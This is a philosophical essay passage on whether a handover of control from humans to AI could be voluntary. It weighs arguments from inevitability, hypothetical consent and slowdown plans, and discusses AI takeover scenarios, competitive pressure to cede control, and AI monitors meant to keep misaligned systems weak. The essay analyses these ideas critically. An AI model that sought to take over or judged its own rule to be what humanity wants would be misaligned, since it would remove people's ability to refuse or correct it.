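A successionist can grant that competition may push companies into handing control to AI, and that those companies may have no right to consent on everyone else's behalf. They might still reply that the transfer will happen whatever anyone does, that people can gladly accept what they cannot prevent, or that a good enough successor needs nobody's permission. They might also say that humanity could slow down now and make a proper choice later.

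### If succession is coming anyway

Sutton's four-step argument for inevitability depends on researchers continuing their work and nobody being able to stop them, not on anyone acting maliciously. Patel, who was interviewing him, agreed with every step. The argument gives no date, so ten years without a handover to AI would not refute it.

Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded, made the bolder claim in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and unavoidable economics. The history of invention offers some support. Newton and Leibniz worked out calculus independently, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted telephone designs to the American patent office on the same day in 1876. People would still have telephones without Bell, and if today's AI laboratories all closed, others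 would probably build the same systems later.

But these cases concern who invents a technology, not who controls it afterwards. Physics made nuclear weapons possible, and several countries built them, but physics does not determine who gives the order to launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can easily inspect the other's command systems, so the promise may be worth little. Still, if rivalry made handing control to AI unavoidable anywhere, one would expect it in nuclear war, where leaders may have only minutes to decide. Both leaders nevertheless said they preferred to refuse together.

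Economic incentives are less fixed than physics because legislation can change them. In the temptation game, Alder gains 2 by handing over control if Birch keeps people in charge (4 instead of 2), and 1 if Birch also hands it over (1 instead of 0). If handing over control carried a fine of more than 2, keeping it would be the better choice in both cases. Somebody would have to impose the fine on every competitor. That may be impossible, but the obstacle would be political, and people sometimes overcome such obstacles.

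Sutton predicts succession either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, and he says that some of the possible outcomes are better than others. Even if he is right, people might still influence which kind of successor they get, how soon, and on what terms. The least certain step in his argument is the last, that the most intelligent things around will gain power. The most intelligent people in a country seldom run it, because voters, courts and police have power too. But this example is less reassuring if the gap between superintelligence and people is more like the gap between people and chimpanzees.

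If the argument succeeds, however, it is hard to present the transfer as something humanity chose. An eclipse will happen whatever anyone decides, and nobody would say that the people below had consented to it. If a handover is inevitable in that way, calling it peaceful means only that nobody will fight.

A successionist can answer that some things are inevitable because people are sure to choose them. A father who finds his small child hungry will certainly feed her, and he does so freely. This is a good answer, and it would escape the dilemma if people were sure to want AI in charge, but the American polls suggest that most do not. Sutton doesn't rely on people wanting it either. His first step is that nobody can arrange a different outcome, so the succession he predicts would happen even if most participants regretted it. Each laboratory would decide for itself, and its decision would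 be predictable because its rivals would have left it no good alternative, but that predictability doesn't answer doubts about whether the decision is voluntary.

Sutton also replies that most people have never had much influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, and he recommends working on one's own goals and family. This is a fair description of most people's power, but having no say in who holds power now does not amount to choosing who holds it next. The advice also suits the heads of AI laboratories badly, because what they treat as their own local goals will affect everybody else.

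### Agreement without approval

Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI, thinks many people in the AI industry may accept a handover only because they believe nobody can stop it. Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026) adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that the view is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. If he is right, the number of insiders who expect a handover is very weak evidence of how many want one.

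Ball himself says he despises the consensus. His evidence against it is that the labour market has withstood rapid advances in AI. He argues that if someone had described today's systems to a believer five or ten years ago, the believer would probably have predicted far more joblessness, and far more loss of human power in general, than there has been. He thinks people can use AI to expand their own abilities without surrendering control to it.

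The argument is useful against anyone who assumes that capability leads directly to control. People do not automatically give a job to a machine that could do it, and each year of delay gives them more time to make rules. But Ball is guessing what other people would have predicted. Employment is also a poor measure of control, because the chief executive who clicks "yes, go ahead" all day still has a job. Alder might employ as many people as ever in the year its directors lost the ability to overrule the system.

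Ball concedes that competition could prove him wrong. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". This is the case in which Birch drives Alder out of business. Ball's optimism therefore depends on human-run companies remaining competitive, or on somebody protecting them if they do not.

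Belief in inevitability can also help cause a handover. In the fear game, Alder keeps people in charge as long as it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that Birch will too. Suppose its board puts the chance at 60 per cent. Keeping control is then worth 2.4 and handing over 2.2, so the board keeps control. Now a respected forecaster persuades the board that nobody can stop the change, and its estimate falls to 30 per cent. Keeping control is now worth 1.2 and handing over 1.6, so the board hands over. If Birch's board has heard the same forecast, both companies hand over, which neither wanted, and the forecaster will seem to have been right. But he was wrong that nobody could stop the change, because both companies could have kept control with the same payoffs.

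Something similar may be happening among institutions. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) attacks what he calls the myth that we can do nothing. He observes that the leaders of AI companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say they could not stop because of the race with China. Each may be right that it cannot stop the race alone, but they might still be able to stop it together, and they cannot find out by each deferring to the others.

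### Gladly staying in a locked room

The Axios report by Mills described the quarrel among AI leaders as a debate over whether humans should "willingly step aside". John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that an act can be both voluntary and necessary, which would mean that someone could step aside willingly even if he had no alternative. In Locke's example, people carry a sleeping man into a room with someone he has long wanted to meet, and lock him in. He wakes up, is delighted with the company, and stays. Locke thought nobody would doubt that the man stays voluntarily, although he is not free to leave.

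Harry Frankfurt extended the idea in a 1969 paper, "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility". Black wants Jones to do something and can reliably make him do it, for example by interfering with his brain. Black would rather not intervene unless he has to, so he waits to see what Jones decides. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, and Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black there. Frankfurt also described people who are threatened after they have already decided to do what the threat demands. One of them ignores the threat and acts on his original decision. Another is so frightened that he forgets his own reasons and acts only to avoid the penalty. Frankfurt proposed that someone is not responsible for an action if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

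Frankfurt was writing about moral responsibility, and consent may require more. But his view helps the successionist, because it makes a person's actual reasons matter more than the number of options she had. Olsaretti's alternatives account gives reasons the same importance, so on that account too, a woman with no acceptable alternative can act voluntarily if she would have made the same choice anyway.

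Suppose Alder's directors admire AI management and would hand over control even if Birch did not exist. Competition would push them into it if they hesitated, as Black would push Jones, but they never hesitate. Their handover is therefore voluntary, even if refusing would have bankrupted them.

Locke and Frankfurt offer no such help to directors who act from fear. These directors would have kept people in charge if they had trusted Birch to do the same. They hand over control because they expect to lose badly otherwise, so they resemble the man who acts only to avoid the penalty. Signing without protest does not make their handover willing, just as Locke's man does not become a willing guest when he tries the door, finds it locked and sits down again.

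Directors who act from temptation are a mixed case. They hope to take Birch's customers, so they are not simply giving in to Birch, but they don't get those customers when both companies hand over control. They are willing to use AI to win, but that doesn't mean they are willing to live in an industry that AI runs.

By this test, Alexander accepts a handover willingly, since he says he would rather let a fully aligned AI choose humanity's direction. The laboratory employee Teslo met does not, because he told her it was not his preferred outcome. She found him resigned, as if someone else had already settled the question. Counting both men as supporters of a peaceful handover would hide that difference.

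Even sincere approval of succession can come from having no alternative. People who cannot change their situation often come to like it, partly because disliking it is tiring. The ancient Stoics compared a person facing fate to a dog tied to a moving cart, which can trot along or be dragged but cannot choose the road. Sutton's advice to feel pride in AIs is similar. He says "It's our choice", but the choice is about how to feel, and pride is a sensible choice if succession really cannot be stopped. If people first persuade themselves that succession is inevitable and then learn to take pride in it, their pride is not evidence that they would have chosen it.

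Locke's man can also accept only his own confinement. If his captors had locked nine other people in the room who were hammering on the door to get out, his enjoyment of the conversation would not make their stay voluntary.

### If the successor needs nobody's permission

Some successionists could drop the appeal to consent. They could argue that if AI minds would be wiser, happier and longer-lived than ours, a future full of them would be so much better that humanity has no right to block it. Ginevra Lily Davis goes further in "The Silicon Man", an essay that Teslo considers the best account of this attitude. She writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon", and compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Sutton also asks people to take the universe's point of view. He sees the arrival of designed minds as the fourth great stage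 in its history, after stars, planets and life.

People accept some transfers that the losing side never agreed to. A city can take a family's house to build a hospital if it follows the law and pays a fair price. The city openly argues that the hospital is important enough to justify taking the house without the family's consent, and the family can dispute this in court. A successionist could similarly defend a handover as a justified imposition.

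Patel pressed Sutton on what kind of change AI succession would bring. The industrial revolution and the Bolshevik revolution were both changes, Patel said, and a Russian who disliked the tsar would have been wise to ask which kind to expect. The argument from value supports giving control to a successor that deserves it, but a race gives control to whichever system is ready first. If a more careful laboratory needed another five years to build a kinder mind, its rivals would have handed control to their own systems before it finished. Successionists who care most about the successor's quality therefore have a strong reason to want the race to stop.

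In a gentler version of this reply, people would consent to a handover if they were fully informed, even if they refuse today. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and doctors rely on something like it in emergencies. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim can say that the victim would have agreed if asked. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

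The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He was discussing John Rawls, who had asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin imagined owning a painting without knowing its value. He would have accepted $100 for it on Monday if someone had offered. On Tuesday he discovers that it is worth much more. The would-be buyer cannot demand the painting for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that Dworkin would have sold it on Monday.

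Dworkin's seller would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas the successionist imagines people who know everything relevant. But more knowledge doesn't turn an imagined agreement into a real one. Even if an expert would happily sell her identical painting at today's price, I still haven't sold mine. Dworkin allowed that an imagined agreement can draw attention to good reasons for an arrangement, such as that it would serve everyone's interests. Those reasons then have to justify the arrangement on their own.

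The comparison with the accident victim also fails, because humanity can be asked. A surgeon may presume consent only when he cannot ask the patient. If a conscious, competent patient refuses, he must not operate, even if he is sure that she would have agreed had she been better informed. Nor may he rely on someone who stands to gain to report what she would have said. If Ines's nephew took over her house and explained that she would certainly have signed if she had understood her own interests, her family would want to ask Ines herself. An AI that worked out humanity's informed wishes and found that they included its own rule would have the same conflict of interest as the nephew, however honest it was.

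Hypothetical consent may even count against a handover under competitive pressure. If companies knew every possible outcome and could make a binding deal, they would all agree to refuse in both the fear game and the temptation game. They would agree to a handover only if they really preferred AI to be in control, and in that case one could ask them instead of relying on hypothetical consent.

A successionist who uses any version of this defence no longer claims that people chose the handover. The handover may still be justified, just as the city may be right about the hospital, but she can no longer call it a gift. Sutton wanted change to be voluntary, and this defence is for changes that someone imposes.

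### Slowing down before choosing

Perhaps the only problem is that everything is happening too fast. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for postponing the decision. *AI 2040* presents a scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Teslo calls the document the most concrete account of handover that she knows.

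*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which the United States and China make a deal each can verify to ban runaway intelligence explosions, then spend a cautious decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that AI laboratories would have to be more open about their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six writers, told Axios that delay "gives society more time to prepare". He also wants to keep unprecedented power out of a few hands, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox. Alexander supports the plan, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) asks what it would take to tell our children honestly "that we rose to the occasion".

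The later-choice reply answers competitive compulsion much better than the others, because it tries to remove the pressure. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, describes the aim as a regime in which no state could safely break the deal by turning a large computing cluster into a sudden superintelligence project. A government could then keep people in charge without expecting to lose badly as a result, so it would have a real alternative if it later chose to hand over control.

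The deal would be a product of rivalry, since each government would sign mainly to stop the other from racing. But both would get an outcome they preferred, so this first step would be about as voluntary as international agreements ever are. It is more doubtful that the decision at the end of the decade would be voluntary, because that depends on who takes part, when they decide and what they could do if they wanted to refuse.

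Two governments would take the first decision. Their citizens are about a fifth of humanity, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out. Plan A would spread power more widely by letting many more companies and countries catch up with the leaders. This makes a monopoly less likely, but it also creates more rivals, any of which might hand control to AI. Suppose Alder has fourteen competitors instead of one, and keeping people in charge would ruin it if even one of them handed over control. If each competitor independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping people in charge, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49 per cent. With the payoffs of the fear game, that is just too low for Alder to keep control. If inspections raise each competitor's chance to 99 per cent, the combined chance is about 87 per cent and Alder can wait. Spreading power widely is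 therefore compatible with a free choice only if the inspections are very good.

The moment for deciding could also pass without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz cites a warning about this kind of handoff from Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Apollo wants the government to require reports that would quickly show how much of the work at AI companies is already automated. For example, a parliament that debates the handover in 2040 may find that most of it happened in 2036. Ball expects people to make much of the policy for advanced AI "in a state of crisis", when a handover would be harder to notice.

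A later choice also requires the power to refuse. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, even with the slowdown. The weavers' grandchildren could strike because factories needed them, but most voters in 2040 would have nothing to withhold except their votes, and they would depend on AI systems that did nearly all the work. Keeping the process reversible is meant to protect them, and it is the right aim. But people can have the full legal right to refuse AI and still depend on it so completely that hardly anyone would dare. The plan would need to preserve people's ability to manage without AI as well as their legal right to refuse it.

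### When rivals set the date

*AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) lists five versions of handover: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and, last, the "God" version that Alexander favours. The names suggest very different amounts of power. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic, and several times it removed elected governments and later let civilians govern again. An AI guardian of that type would let people run their own affairs until they crossed a line it was defending. A president normally serves a fixed term and can lose an election. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

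People under an AI president or a parliament of AIs could still refuse if they kept the right to vote it out. Under an AI guardian or watchman, they would keep control of most things, but perhaps not of the AI itself. Under an AI "God", their only chance to refuse would be before its rule began. Alexander wants "us" to be satisfied that the AI is aligned before we tell it to arrange the world, but a single person could type that instruction. Unless somebody sets up a procedure, whoever has access to the system at the time will make the choice.

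Parekh would prefer billions of AIs working for eight billion people to one or two AIs in charge. That avoids a single ruler, but it doesn't remove competition. If my AI has to ask me before it signs a contract and yours doesn't have to ask you, yours will get the better contracts, and I will soon be tempted to stop requiring mine to ask.

Alexander's calm inspection also requires time, and there might be little of it under another of his proposals. In "Against SURA" (short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), he argues against the idea that people at reckless AI companies should immediately stop and raise the alarm. He wants to keep open what he calls plan C. Under this plan, the more careful companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies overtake them.

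Under plan C, a company's release date depends on its rivals. Suppose a careful company needs three years to satisfy itself that its system is aligned, but has a lead of nine months. It will release the system after nine months, satisfied or not, because waiting longer would give the advantage to someone worse. Releasing the system would not put it in charge, but if the company also planned to hand over control, it would have to finish its inspection on its competitors' schedule. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects with only medium confidence that the plan amounts in practice to an openly domineering one. In both plans, people who consider themselves the good side race to build powerful AI before the bad side can. His comparison seems right as far as consent is concerned, because the deadline is the same even though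 the motives are more attractive in plan C.

A company may have more choice about that first step than plan C implies. Irving (2026) defends a limited or conditional pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A leading laboratory would stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. Suppose Alder and Birch are in the fear game and have both handed over control. Each gets 1 a year, and going back is still easy. If Alder returns to human control for a year, it gets 0 that year instead of 1. If Birch follows, both then get 4 a year. If only one year remains after the experiment, it is worth trying when the chance that Birch will follow is above one third, and if five years remain, that threshold falls to one in fifteen.

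Irving acknowledges that this would be difficult. A company that pauses conditionally has to judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals are following, and he notes that companies seldom act on such evidence. It must also survive the trial year. But a company that could have survived the trial and never considered it cannot say that its rivals left it no alternative.

### Whether people could go on refusing

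A delay is useful only if it leaves people a stable alternative to handing over control. Mowshowitz thinks there is no such alternative as long as superintelligence exists. In December 2026 he wrote that every alternative he had seen either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. He thinks the leaders of AI companies are hoping that somebody will find a solution, perhaps with the help of wiser AIs. Until somebody does, he would rather that nobody built superintelligent AI.

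Alder's history gives a reason to believe him. Once a system exists that makes better decisions than any board, every company that insists on human approval is at a daily disadvantage. A law can keep companies from dropping human approval for a while, but each country that enforces it has the same competitive reason to relax it. The better the AI becomes, the more a single defector gains. Keeping people in charge would then take constant effort from everyone, because one lapse would be enough for a permanent handover.

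Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagrees that people will inevitably lose control to AI, and wants them to keep it with the help of AI monitors. As Mowshowitz describes Barak's plan, aligned AI systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. People would need to keep most AI systems trustworthy, but would not have to outthink a superintelligence themselves, much as a government can keep order without being stronger than all its citizens combined.

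Both men think the present course leads to a loss of control, and Barak says it will happen quickly. His plan needs a limit on progress that he does not know how to set, and it deals mainly with AI that disobeys. A company like Birch could have perfectly obedient AI and still tell it to run everything because its directors wanted to win, and monitors that watch for misaligned machines would find nothing wrong.

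Mowshowitz's proposed ban on building superintelligence faces part of his own objection, since it also requires rivals to refuse together, and they would have the usual reasons to break it. But refusing early may be easier than refusing late. While training the most powerful systems takes enormous data centres, inspectors at least have something to look for, whereas nobody can see from outside whether a board has stopped overruling its AI. Rivals also gain less by breaking the ban while there is no finished superintelligence to steal or switch on. This advantage would disappear if a small laboratory discovered how to build such a system with little computing power. How long people have to make a free choice may therefore depend more on how long dangerous AI requires enormous computing power to build than on when they feel ready to choose.
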